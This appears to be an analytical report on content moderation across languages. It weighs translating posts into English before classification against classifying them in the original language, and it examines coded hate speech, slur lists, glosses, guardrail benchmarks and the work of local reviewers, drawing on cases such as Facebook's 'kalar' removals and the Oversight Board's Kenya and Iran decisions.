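Translating first did better than classifiers trained on other data in 13 of 16 languages. It did better than classifiers trained on matching data in only three of seven languages (Amharic, German and Turkish). The scores were equal to two decimal places in French and Italian, and translation scored 0.01 lower in Spanish. It was clearly worse only in Russian.

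Four of the 13 wins mean little because both routes scored below 0.5, which is worse than chance, in Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu. These four datasets and the Hindi one come from the same collection, so the collection may be part of the problem. Neither route beat chance in six languages. Translation wins in nine of the other ten, and the exception is Levantine Arabic, a dialect.

The Amharic score of 0.99 is surprising because Amharic had by far the least web text of the 17 languages and the translator, Llama 3.1 8B, is a small model. A peculiarity of the dataset may explain it better than excellent translation does.

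#### How fair the comparison was

The method favored translation because the researchers paired five translators with four classifiers that supported English, then reported the best of the 20 combinations for each language. Only one of the tested classifiers supported Thai, so classifying the original Thai text gave a single score. The highest of 20 scores tends to be better than a single score, even if the two routes are equally good. When the researchers used the same multilingual classifier for both routes, translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages, although they again chose the best translator for each language.

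The in-language classifiers were also weak. In 13 of the 16 languages, the best in-language option available was an older multilingual classifier based on DistilBERT, a small language model. In-language scores averaged 0.63 across all 16 languages, and translated scores averaged 0.70. *Omnilingual MT* reports that its classifier OmniTOX reached an average AUC of 0.82 in 30 languages without translation, after learning from toxicity labels only in English and Spanish. The test data were different, so the averages aren't directly comparable, but a newer in-language classifier might have outscored translation in some of the languages where translation did better.

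#### Where translation helps most

With the classifiers held fixed, translating first helped more when the translations into English were better and when the language had more web text. Both patterns weaken the practical case for translation, because the languages with the fewest labelled posts also tend to have the worst machine translation. *Translate, then Detect* acknowledges that translating first could widen the gap between well-resourced languages and others.

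The researchers measured translation quality on general sentences, but a translator can handle these well and still mistranslate slang, as the tests on Chinese social media showed.

The results are good evidence that translation can help a platform find toxic posts when its in-language classifiers are weak. But the datasets don't separate coded posts from overt ones, so the results don't show which kind translation finds.

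### When the same model reads both versions

In *Translate, then Detect*, translating a post usually also meant sending it to a different classifier. Other researchers have given one model both the original and the translation, which comes closer to isolating the effect of translation.

In 2024, Chan and colleagues had GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, classify both the original posts and its own English translations of them. They then fine-tuned the model on labelled posts and repeated the test. The table shows recall.

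| Language | Original | Translated | Original, after fine-tuning | Translated, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 89% | 68% | 83% | 75% |
| Chinese | 74% | 66% | 80% | 74% |
| Mixed English and Tamil | 50% | 29% | 48% | 34% |

Translation lowered recall in every case. Fine-tuning narrowed the gap, but the model still caught more harm in the original.

Lost meaning probably explains only part of the drop in recall. In the Tamil-English test without fine-tuning, precision rose from 28% to 35% after translation. Recall divided by precision gives the number of flags per harmful post, which fell from about 1.75 to 0.84. GPT-3.5 therefore flagged fewer than half as many posts in English, and some of the lost recall may come from a higher threshold for flagging.

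The paper concludes that Chinese suffered most from translation. That conclusion rests on an agreement score for translated Chinese that matches the Tamil-English score to four decimal places, which looks like a copying error. Recall dropped more in the other two languages.

#### Translated captions on memes

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Native Memes to Global Moderation*, found a similar penalty with newer models. They collected memes originally made in Arabic, Bengali, English, German, Italian and Spanish, and translated the captions with Google Translate. They then tested hateful meme detection on seven models that process both images and text, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick. They report that translation lowered F1 for every model.

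They explain that translation often turned Bengali sarcasm and Arabic dialect into harmless-looking statements, but don't count these cases. Translation also caused false alarms. One Arabic meme joked about a couple's quarrel with an exaggerated complaint, and its literal translation, "You made me hate girls," looked like hatred of women.

The test differed from moderation of ordinary posts because the researchers left any text inside the images untranslated. The models often had to combine an English caption with a picture containing Arabic or Bengali, which could lower the scores even if the caption's meaning survived. Native speakers gave the English translations of a sample of German captions full marks for preserving meaning, yet the paper describes the drop in F1 as universal, so something other than lost meaning was probably involved.

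#### Why the studies disagree

These results are compatible with those of *Translate, then Detect*. If a platform has only a weak classifier in the original language, translation lets it use a better English one, which can make up for the lost meaning. There is no such gain when the same capable model reads both versions, but translation can still lose meaning.

Translation can still help a small model that understands English much better than the original language. *Translate, then Detect* also had Llama 3.1 8B judge posts directly, and the model was more accurate on translations from six of the seven lowest-resource languages.

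### The Urdu experiment

Kara-Isitt and colleagues examined how the labels on individual posts changed after translation, which can't be seen from overall scores. Five models each labelled about 4,550 Urdu posts as hate, offensive or normal, then translated the posts into English and labelled the translations.

GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B date from 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash date from 2025. By August 2026, the researchers could no longer access the Qwen and Llama models through the services they had used. The last column of the table was calculated by subtraction.

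| Model | Label changed | Flagged only in English | Flagged only in Urdu (upper limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18.0% | 2.4% | 15.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.3% | 3.6% | 12.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.9% | 4.3% | 11.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.6% | 9.9% | 21.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 6.5% | 20.8% |

The paper emphasises posts that a model flagged only in English, which it calls "missed in Urdu". These posts seem to support translating first, but the paper doesn't report how many posts a model flagged in Urdu and passed in English, which is where flattening would appear.

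GPT-4o changed its label on 18.0% of posts, and 2.4% of all posts went from normal to hate or offensive. The other 15.6% either went from hate or offensive to normal or switched between hate and offensive, so 15.6% is the upper limit on flattening. A switch between the two harmful labels doesn't count as flattening, because the model flagged the post both times.

The true figures could be much lower than these limits, but they aren't zero for Qwen and Llama. A chart in the paper shows posts moving from "hate" and "offensive" to "normal", most visibly for these two models. So translation may have hidden more harm than it revealed, or less.

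Even an exact count of the posts that a model flagged in Urdu but not in translation would not measure flattening. Some of those posts may have been harmless, in which case translation corrected a false alarm. The count would also miss posts that translation flattened if the model had already failed to understand them in Urdu, because it would have flagged neither version.

There may be many harmful posts of this last kind. Before translation, all five models classified as normal 1,216 posts that the original annotators had labelled as hate. That is more than a fifth of the posts in the experiment. Nobody has reviewed them, and some may be labelling errors; one, for example, defended a religious minority.

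#### The effect of the translator

The researchers checked whether the results depended on each model translating its own input. On a sample of 125 posts, they gave translations from Google Translate and a small version of NLLB-200 to GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini.

GPT-4o changed 14.4% of its labels with its own translations, 12.0% with Google's and 24.8% with NLLB's. Its upper limit on posts flagged only in Urdu rose from 11.2% with its own translations to 19.2% with NLLB's. Claude's upper limit rose from 6.4% to 17.6%, while the share it flagged only in English fell from 3.2% to 1.6%. The sample is so small that one post is 0.8 percentage points, but the pattern suggests that a weaker translator mainly hides harm or changes how severe it appears, and reveals little extra harm.

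#### The effect of script

People usually write Urdu in Nastaliq, a style of the Perso-Arabic script, but many use Latin letters on social media. Every model changed the fewest labels on two datasets, one of Urdu in Latin letters and one that mixed such Urdu with English. Kara-Isitt and colleagues suggest that Urdu in Latin letters shares more words and word fragments with English.

This is weak evidence about script, because the researchers had only one dataset for each of these two forms, with different posts from those in Nastaliq. They also converted the mixed dataset's original emotion labels into harm labels. A label that stays the same can be wrong both times, for example if a model doesn't recognise an insult in Latin letters and then translates it into something harmless.

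### How an average hides coded speech

Suppose a platform has 1,000 harmful posts, of which 950 are overt and 50 are coded. The recall figures below are invented.

| Harmful posts caught | In-language classification | Translate-then-classify |
|---|---|---|
| Overt (of 950) | 665 (70%) | 760 (80%) |
| Coded (of 50) | 20 (40%) | 5 (10%) |
| All (of 1,000) | 685 (68.5%) | 765 (76.5%) |

Translating first does better by 8 percentage points overall, but it catches only 5 coded posts instead of 20. A platform that looked only at the bottom row would switch to translation without noticing that it now missed three-quarters of the coded posts it used to catch.

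The result depends on how common coded posts are. Let s be their share of all harmful posts. Translation gains 10 points of recall on the overt posts and loses 30 points on the coded ones, so it is better overall when

0.10(1 − s) > 0.30s,

which is true when s is below 25%. At s = 30%, in-language classification would catch 61% of harmful posts and translation 59%. People who see the platform removing overt posts may switch to codes, so the route that wins at first could lose later.

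Overall recall also counts every miss equally. In the example, translation catches 95 more overt posts and 15 fewer coded ones. If missing a coded post does more than about 6.3 times (95 divided by 15) as much damage as missing an overt one, in-language classification is better even at s = 5%. That could be true of a coded call for ethnic violence before an election, but probably not of a coded insult that few people understand.

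The example leaves out false alarms. If translating first caught more overt posts only because it flagged more posts of every kind, an in-language classifier with a lower threshold might do equally well.

### Whether platforms should stop translating

Translation can therefore lose coded meaning without being the worse choice. Without it, a platform could have almost no automatic detection in languages that lack an adequate classifier. In Ukrainian, translation raised the AUC from 0.64 to 0.85, which is a large gain to give up for coded posts that the in-language classifier might miss anyway.

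The case against translation is stronger when a platform has an in-language classifier trained on similar posts, or a language model that reads the language well. Translation then helps little with overt posts, so there is little benefit to offset any coded meaning it loses. For dialect and mixed-language posts, Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026) warn in *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* that translation errors can carry over into the classifier's output. They recommend treating translation as a deliberate design choice rather than a neutral preparatory step. A platform could reasonably translate Ukrainian posts and classify Levantine Arabic ones directly.

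Instead of translating, platforms with few labelled posts can train a model on several languages whose hate speech data transfer well to one another. In the 14-language study, Bokaei and colleagues found that this raised F1 by 1 to 6 points in 12 languages. Pooling all 14 languages without balancing them worked badly for some, lowering F1 by 16 points each in Persian and Malay. A platform can also use both methods on the same post, as the next section discusses.

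### What data would settle the question

None of these studies reports recall separately for coded and overt posts on both routes. A suitable dataset would start with posts in the original language. Readers who know the local slang and codes would judge which posts are harmful and label each harmful one as overt or coded.

The labels that Bokaei and colleagues used for Persian are a good model. The annotators separated explicit from implicit hate, recorded how the writer conveyed it, marked the relevant words and noted whether the tweet named its target. The target was implicit in 35% of hateful tweets, while the hatred itself was implicit in 7%. When the target is implicit, a translator could easily keep the hostility and lose the clue to whom the tweet attacks.

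A separate group of English readers would judge only the translations, and comparing the two sets of judgments would give f.

Both routes would also have to classify the same posts, with thresholds that produce the same number of false alarms. Researchers could then count the coded posts that only the in-language route caught and those that only the translated route caught. The difference between these counts would be the net effect of translation on coded speech, which the Urdu figures don't measure. The test should also include harmless uses of the same expressions, such as a Swahili post about a spotted dress.

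The test would also need both well-resourced and low-resource languages, and some codes that came into use after the models' training data ended. Researchers should test current language models on the original and translated versions of each post, alongside specialised classifiers for each route, to separate the effect of translation from that of a better classifier.

Such a dataset would require a lot of labeling. To measure a recall of 40% to within about 5 percentage points, researchers need around 400 coded posts in each language. The Persian collection contains roughly 217 implicit tweets among 10,000, so at that rate they would have to label more than 18,000 posts per language. A random sample would probably have to be larger, because half of the Persian tweets were chosen to include many with high hate scores. Searching for known codes would reduce the labeling, but it would miss new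 codes.

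## Ways to keep the coded meaning, and what they cost

Platforms can act on coded speech before anyone builds such a dataset. They can search a post for known codes before translating it, add an explanation to the English translation, or compare verdicts on the original and the translation. They can also give the original to a classifier or a person familiar with local usage.

### Lists of local terms

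With a term list, a program searches the original post for coded words, so it still finds *madoadoa* when the English translation mentions only spots. The platform then has to decide what to do with matching posts. According to the Oversight Board's *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur*, Meta's system can either queue them for human review or remove them automatically.

The main objection to such lists is that people mostly use coded words innocently. *Decoding Islamophobic Discourse* (2025) gives the example of "abdul", a part of many Muslim names that some people also use as a slur on extremist platforms. The paper recommends that platforms add such terms to their moderation. A platform that removed every post containing "abdul" would probably remove mostly posts by and about people with that name.

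Suppose 10,000 posts contain a term and 3% of them, or 300, use it as code. The platform can flag every post with the term, or it can run a detector designed to separate coded uses from harmless ones. In this example, the detector catches 80% of the coded posts and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones.

| | Posts flagged | Correct flags | Precision | Coded posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every use | 10,000 | 300 | 3% | 0 |
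| Use the detector | 725 | 240 | 33% | 60 |

The detector wrongly flags only 5% of the 9,700 harmless posts, but that is still 485 posts. If the platform removed every flagged post, it would take down two harmless posts for every harmful one.

In general, if p is the share of coded uses, r the recall and a the false-alarm rate, then

precision = rp / (rp + a(1 − p)).

The detector in this example would need a false-alarm rate of about 2.5% to reach a precision of 50%. Precision also depends on how often people are using the word in its coded sense. If the coded share rose to 30% before an election, the same detector would have a precision of 87%.

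Human review answers much of the objection well. At one minute per post, a person could check the 725 flagged posts in about 12 hours, compared with 167 hours for all 10,000. A reviewer who knew the code would remove the 240 harmful posts and leave the 485 harmless ones up, but wouldn't see the 60 harmful posts that the detector missed.

#### The "kalar" removals

Word matching can penalize harmless posts, as it did on Facebook in Myanmar in 2017. "Kalar" can be a slur, but it also refers more generally to people of Indian origin and appears in everyday Burmese words. *Facebook 'ban' of anti-Muslim slur sparks Myanmar outcry* (The Express Tribune, 2017) says dozens of users reported that May that Facebook had temporarily blocked them after they posted the word. One man had joked about eating bean soup (*kalar pal hin*) while sitting in a chair (*kalar htaing*). Another could not post, like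 or share anything for 24 hours after he wrote that Facebook was deleting posts containing the word.

Global Voices' *Facebook Bans Racist Word ‘Kalar’ in Myanmar, Triggers Collateral Censorship* (2017) described similar complaints from people who had discussed the term or expressed concern about its use. About 1,400 people showed interest in a protest event called "We own Kalar".

Facebook's stated policy was narrower. Allan (2017), one of the company's policy executives, wrote in *Hard Questions* that Facebook removed "kalar" only when someone used it to attack a person or group. He admitted that the company had recently struggled to enforce this, mainly because the context was hard to understand. He wrote that it had since got it right, but gave no error rates.

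He also did not explain how Facebook searched for the word. A program that looks only for the written characters would match the words for the soup and the chair as well as the slur, which fits what users reported.

Dismissing a match whenever its English translation looks harmless would clear such mistakes, since "bean soup" and "chair" would read as harmless. But three months later, Facebook's translation tool turned the call to kill every "kalar" into a remark about a rainbow, so this rule would have dismissed that post too.

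#### "Death to" or "down with"

A literal translation can also make a harmless post look like a threat. Iranian protesters often use the slogan *marg bar Khamenei*, which literally means "death to Khamenei" but is commonly understood as "down with Khamenei". In July 2022 a Facebook user posted it in the caption to a cartoon that showed the beard of Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, as a fist holding a chained and blindfolded woman.

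According to the Oversight Board's *Iran protest slogan* (2023), a reviewer removed the post as a threat after another user reported it. Facebook barred the author from creating almost any content for seven days and from posting in groups for 30 days. Its automated systems then closed the author's appeal without a review.

The reviewer had followed Meta's internal guidance, which generally allowed people to write "death to" somebody but required reviewers to remove the phrase if the target fell into a high-risk category on a confidential list. Heads of state were one such category. Meta allowed "down with" for any target, so whether the post stayed up depended on whether the slogan was taken to mean "death to" or "down with". Fluency in Persian would not have solved the problem, because the guidance required reviewers to ignore other clues that the slogan was rhetorical.

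A list entry that always explained *marg bar* as "down with" would also be wrong. The Oversight Board pointed out that *marg bar Salman Rushdie* is different, given the fatwa against the novelist and the attempts on his life. It concluded that no universal rule could work. An entry would need to cover the target and the political situation as well as the words.

Meta had temporarily allowed the slogan during two earlier periods of protest and once around an election, but not during the 2022 protests. It restored the post in August 2022, after the government's National Day of Hijab and Chastity, which critics had been using to organise protests. In January 2023 the Oversight Board ruled that the post had never broken the rules and asked Meta to allow the slogan during protests in Iran. Meta agreed in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Involving a Cartoon Depicting Iran’s Supreme Leader* to do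 so immediately.

The Oversight Board later found about 30% more Instagram posts with the phrase after its decision than before, but no statistically significant difference on Facebook groups and pages, according to Meta's *Empowering Political Speech During Protests* (2025). The Instagram increase is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could reflect changes in the protests rather than the new guidance. The lack of a clear change on Facebook makes the guidance's effect less certain.

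### Keeping a list accurate

The Kenyan word *tugeges* shows how quickly an entry can go out of date. It comes from a Kikuyu term for a person so confused that they stare vacantly. During the 2022 election, many people used it for Kikuyu voters who they thought had not considered the consequences of their vote. Meta added it to its slur list for Swahili markets in January 2024 and defined it as "retarded Kikuyu".

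In February 2025 a Facebook user commented that a politician's statement was meant for "tugeges", a reference to his supporters. An automated system removed the comment, and a moderator upheld the removal on appeal. By then many Kenyans used the word for blindly loyal voters of any ethnicity. Meta took the word off the list in July 2025, after the Oversight Board asked about it, and restored the comment five months after it was posted.

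Meta therefore listed the word more than a year after the election that had made it popular, and kept it on the list for another 18 months. The Oversight Board thought the entry was arguably out of date from the start. Meta audits its lists, but how often depends on the staff and regional expertise it allocates. It plans to keep automatically removing listed slurs in Swahili markets until Kenya's 2027 election, so any other outdated entries could lead it to remove more political comments.

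Meta lets some users erase a first strike against their account by completing a short course on the rules. Meta's *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur* (2025) reports that more than 80% of those who started the course in early 2025 finished it. The course reduces the penalty for a wrongful removal but doesn't correct the list that caused it.

#### Who decides what a term means

The Legal Journal on Technology's public comment on the case, *TLJTs Response to Meta Oversight Board* (2025), called Meta's definition of *tugeges* an extreme misinterpretation. But Kenya's National Cohesion and Integration Commission, which said in 2023 that it had no plans to ban the word, warned in 2024 that the word "demeans and dehumanizes people". The commission still left it out of its lexicon of hate speech.

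War can make it harder to agree on which words are hateful. Russians and Ukrainians had long called each other *khokhol* ("topknot") and *moskal* ("Muscovite"). After the conflict began in 2014, people on each side started reporting the other side's word as hate speech. Allan wrote that Facebook agreed with both sides after an internal review and began removing both words, and that this was initially unpopular in the two countries.

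A platform can respond to such disputes by asking more people. The Oversight Board wants Meta to consult widely outside the company when it audits its lists, and Lien and Vishwanath have proposed polling local users. If local people disagree about a term, the platform can record each meaning in the term's entry and send matches to a reviewer instead of removing them automatically.

#### Whether to publish the list

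Platforms have a reason to keep their lists secret, because people can use a published list to learn which words to avoid. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) found that people respond to moderation by inventing terms, misspelling words and hinting at what they mean. But secrecy also means that users can't tell why a post disappeared, and local readers can't point out a mistaken entry until it causes a removal.

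In *South Africa Slurs* (2022), the Oversight Board upheld the removal of a post containing a racial slur, but asked Facebook to explain how it enforced its slur list in different markets and why the list was confidential. The Board separately recommended that Meta publish the process and criteria it uses to choose slurs for each market. This would let outsiders criticise the method without giving everyone the full list.

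Secrecy is also more useful for some entries than for others. Kenya's commission has already published *madoadoa*, so a platform gains little by hiding it. A platform has more reason to hide a code that moderators discovered last week, though it could still show the code to local specialists.

#### Finding new terms

Someone has to discover a code before it can go on a list. *Making FETCH! Happen* (Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues, 2024) tested whether software could find English dog whistles. A program received a large collection of posts and a fifth of the known dog whistles in it, and had to find the rest.

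Older methods look for words that appear in similar contexts to known dog whistles. On Twitter posts, the best of them had a precision of 3% and a recall of 1.5%. The researchers' own system, EarShot, turns each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and finds the posts most similar to those with known dog whistles. One version then asks a language model to list the dog whistles in these posts. Another filters the posts first, for example by discarding those that a toxicity classifier scores as harmless, and extracts keywords from the rest.

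The table shows the best result for each version on a measure that gives precision more weight than recall.

| Posts searched | Version of EarShot | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, about 16,000 | Language model | 20.3% | 56.3% |
| Reddit, about 16,000 | Filter and keywords | 14.9% | 13.5% |
| Gab, about 300,000 | Language model | 3.0% | 13.6% |
| Gab, about 300,000 | Filter and keywords | 14.8% | 1.7% |
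| Twitter, 7 million | Language model | 0.9% | 60.3% |
| Twitter, 7 million | Filter and keywords | 10.0% | 1.5% |

The Reddit test was the easiest because every post contained a dog whistle. On Twitter, a person would have to read about 106 of the language model's suggestions to find one known dog whistle. With the filtered version, they would have to read only ten, but it found almost none of the terms.

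Real moderation could be harder than the Twitter test, in which the researchers selected the posts so that one in seven contained a known expression. But the precision figures may be too low, because a new dog whistle counted as a mistake if it wasn't on the researchers' list.

Sasse and colleagues found that EarShot's results leaned towards older and more explicit terms. The toxicity filter probably contributes, because it discards calm posts, where a coded word is most likely to be the only sign of hatred. No system found emoji codes such as the glass of milk. Newer terms such as "jogger", a racist code from 2020, were also difficult to find.

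The language models in the test were small and are now outdated, so current ones may find more. The test covered only English. The researchers warn that a system built around American culture could misjudge expressions elsewhere, and that the system could expose coded language that protects activists or marginalised groups. They recommend that people check its output.

### Translation with a gloss

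A list can also supply a gloss that explains the coded meaning when an accurate translation conveys only the surface one. In an invented example that uses real coded language, someone in Kenya comments *Tuondoe madoadoa* under a photograph of a political rally.

1. The system identifies the language as Swahili and searches the original comment for listed terms. It finds *madoadoa*.
2. It retrieves the list entry, which gives the literal meaning, the coded meaning, the places and situations in which people use the code, and the date when somebody last checked it.
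3. The translator produces "Let's remove the spots."
4. The system adds a note, separate from the translation: "*Madoadoa* literally means 'spots'. In Kenyan politics, some people use it for an ethnic community in the Rift Valley."
5. The system also attaches the caption of the photograph, which mentions the rally.
6. An English-language model or reviewer reads all of this and recognises a possible call to expel the community. The comment goes to a reviewer who knows Kenyan politics.

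The first four steps would be the same for an identical comment under an advertisement for washing powder, but the caption in step 5 would mention laundry, and the comment could stay up. The note has to describe the code as a possibility, because otherwise anyone who mentioned a stain would be accused of using it.

An incorrect gloss can do more harm than no gloss. Attaching Meta's definition of *tugeges* to the comment about a politician's supporters would have given the English translation an ethnic insult that the commenter may not have intended. A gloss also can't help with a code that nobody has listed, or with a joke made up for one post, like the Polish curtains joke.

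The evidence for glosses is encouraging but indirect. De Kock and colleagues, among others, found that extra information in the prompt helped language models explain coded English. In the Chinese buzzword test, however, better explanations barely improved a model's judgments of harm. A platform would therefore need to measure whether the gloss changes the final decision, including on innocent uses of the word.

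#### Retrieved examples

A system can also show the translator examples of good translations instead of a definition. Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Localization*, used this method to build RabakBench, a safety test in Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil. They wanted the translations to keep the insults in the Singlish originals. Ge and colleagues, cited earlier for their human ratings of softened translations, describe the same process in more detail.

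The researchers chose 20 Singlish sentences, about half of them harmful. Three language models translated each one into Chinese, Malay and Tamil, and annotators picked the best versions or wrote their own. Two more rounds of comparison narrowed these to one translation per sentence in each language. The final translation was a machine's for nine of the 20 sentences in Chinese and nine in Tamil, but for only two in Malay, where annotators often preferred colloquial spellings.

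For each new sentence, a program ranked the 20 examples by similarity and put the closest ones into the translator's prompt. Translation worked best with 15 examples for Chinese, 10 for Malay and 20 for Tamil. The Tamil prompts therefore contained every example, and the ranking affected only their order. A platform with thousands of checked translations could retrieve much more relevant examples.

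The researchers checked the method partly through back-translation, translating each result back into Singlish and measuring its similarity to the original. GPT-4o mini's Tamil translations scored 80.5, above its Malay (80.1) and Chinese (77.1) ones. But human annotators rated the Tamil translations by far the lowest and found softened insults in them. The same model translated in both directions, so it may have restored some rudeness that was missing from the Tamil. A platform that relied on back-translation could therefore miss this softening.

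The human ratings cover only translations made with the examples, so they don't show how much the examples helped. Ge and colleagues also did not measure implicit harm. Translating Singlish into Tamil is a different task from translating into English for moderation, but the method would work in the same way.

### Judging both versions

A platform can classify the original and the translation separately and send the post to a human reviewer when the results differ. This can catch a post that the translator has mistranslated or softened, as long as the original-language classifier detects the harm. It can also catch a post that only the English classifier flags.

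In the previous section's invented example, in-language classification caught 685 of 1,000 harmful posts and translate-then-classify caught 765. Using both would catch between 780 and 975, depending on how much their catches overlapped. But it would catch at most 25 of the 50 coded posts, because one route caught 20 and the other 5. Posts that both routes miss produce no disagreement, so nobody reviews them.

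False alarms add to the reviewers' work. If each route wrongly flags 5% of 100,000 harmless posts and the two never flag the same one, reviewers must read 10,000 harmless posts. The Urdu experiment suggests the workload could vary widely. With GPT-4o, between 2.4% and 18.0% of the posts would have gone to a person. Those posts came from datasets collected to study abuse and emotion, so the share might be lower on an ordinary day.

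Current models could reduce unnecessary disagreements. The platform still needs reviewers who can read the original, because someone who sees only the English can't tell which verdict is right.

### Classifiers trained on local posts

A classifier trained on local posts can learn from examples how people use a word, without a list or a translation. If its training data includes posts that use "kalar" as a slur and posts that use it when talking about soup, it can learn to tell the two apart from the surrounding words. Training data in the right language made a large difference in some of the earlier tests, particularly in Arabic.

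Local training can also prevent false alarms. In Singapore, people commonly say "jump down MRT track" (the MRT is the city's metro) to express frustration. Chua and colleagues tested guardrails, programs that screen text for harm, and found that most of them flagged the phrase as serious self-harm.

They tested 13 guardrails on RabakBench. The table gives F1 scores for six of them.

| Guardrail | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
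|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 81.7 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 76.7 |
| LlamaGuard 4 12B | 60.5 | 54.2 | 65.9 | 73.8 |
| WildGuard 7B | 78.9 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 2.3 |
| Perspective | 37.8 | 50.5 | 24.3 | 1.0 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 66.5 | 0.6 | 18.5 | 0.6 |

A guardrail that works in one of Singapore's languages can be almost useless in another. The scores are less useful for judging how good the best systems are, because about 77% of the texts were harmful. A program that flagged everything would have an F1 of roughly 87, higher than the average of any of the 13 systems, but it would be useless on a real platform, where most posts are harmless.

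Other choices make the results harder to apply to social media. The researchers rewrote some forum comments as requests to a chatbot, and deliberately included texts that at least one of five guardrails had misclassified. Four of the five, including AWS's, were also among the 13 they tested, which probably lowered those systems' scores. They also gave each translation the same harm label as its Singlish original. Since annotators had found softened insults in the Tamil translations, some low Tamil scores may reflect milder text rather than the systems' weakness in Tamil.

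Training a classifier on local data doesn't guarantee that it will recognise codes. The models trained on Persian tweets still missed almost all the implicit hatred. The training set has to contain enough coded posts, labelled by people who recognise the codes. Platforms also have to keep adding new examples, as Meta promised to do for emojis.

#### Who pays for the data

Nicholas and Bhatia, in *Toward Better Automated Content Moderation in Low-Resource Languages*, describe the shortage of public data in these languages as a free-rider problem. Every company could benefit from better public data in Basque, for instance, but the company that pays for it gains no advantage over the others. A model that relies on English associations may link the Basque word *uso*, "dove", with peace, although people often use it as a homophobic insult.

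Researchers have little incentive to fill the gap either. Of 5,290 papers that the field's main professional association published between May 2022 and January 2023, only 27 mentioned German in the abstract, though it was the most-mentioned language after English. Most of the papers named no language, which usually means they were about English.

Nicholas and Bhatia recommend that governments, charities and technology companies fund existing groups of local researchers, such as Masakhane for African languages. They point to EVALITA, an Italian event where researchers propose datasets and compete to build the best models for them. Google has used some of the resulting data to evaluate and improve its moderation in Italian. This approach spreads the cost, but a periodic competition is too slow to cover a code that appears a month before an election.

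### Local reviewers and community groups

Someone who knows the place can interpret a code that isn't on any list, notice that a word has changed its meaning and recognise bean soup. All the other methods also need such people to write list entries, check glosses, settle disagreements and label training data.

They can also find mistakes in a platform's own rules. For Internews' *Wait, Who's Timothy McVeigh?*, translators reviewed Facebook's and YouTube's rules in four languages. Facebook's Amharic rules on hate speech contained a term that many Ethiopians regard as a xenophobic dog whistle. In the Arabic rules on incitement, "calls" for violence had become phone calls. Internews recommends that platforms translate such texts together with the people who will use them.

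Platforms have not always asked for this help, or paid for it. WIRED's *How Facebook’s Rise Fueled Chaos and Confusion in Myanmar* reported that Facebook seemingly had little local input when it began removing "kalar" posts. Angry users then blamed the local technology specialists who had been helping the company find dangerous content. A Quechua linguist told Shahid and colleagues that Google had proposed having her community's experts work on language data as volunteers. Small companies in the same study said large companies often wanted their tools and datasets only if they were free.

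Outside groups that do this work may not last. Human Rights Myanmar writes that many organisations monitoring hate speech in the country closed or changed their priorities after the 2021 coup, while funding declined. Its own reports to Facebook achieved little, but it had sent them from ordinary accounts with no visible link to the group, so the result reflects how Facebook treats reports from ordinary users. A direct channel for specialists might work better.

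Cost is a serious objection to relying on local staff, since a platform can't hire a specialist for every dialect and every hour of the day. But it can concentrate specialists where a mistake could contribute to violence. Meta told the Oversight Board that it assigns extra reviewers to "higher risk" markets, including the Persian market. Yet when the Iranian user appealed, Facebook replied that it could not review the case because the pandemic had temporarily reduced its capacity.
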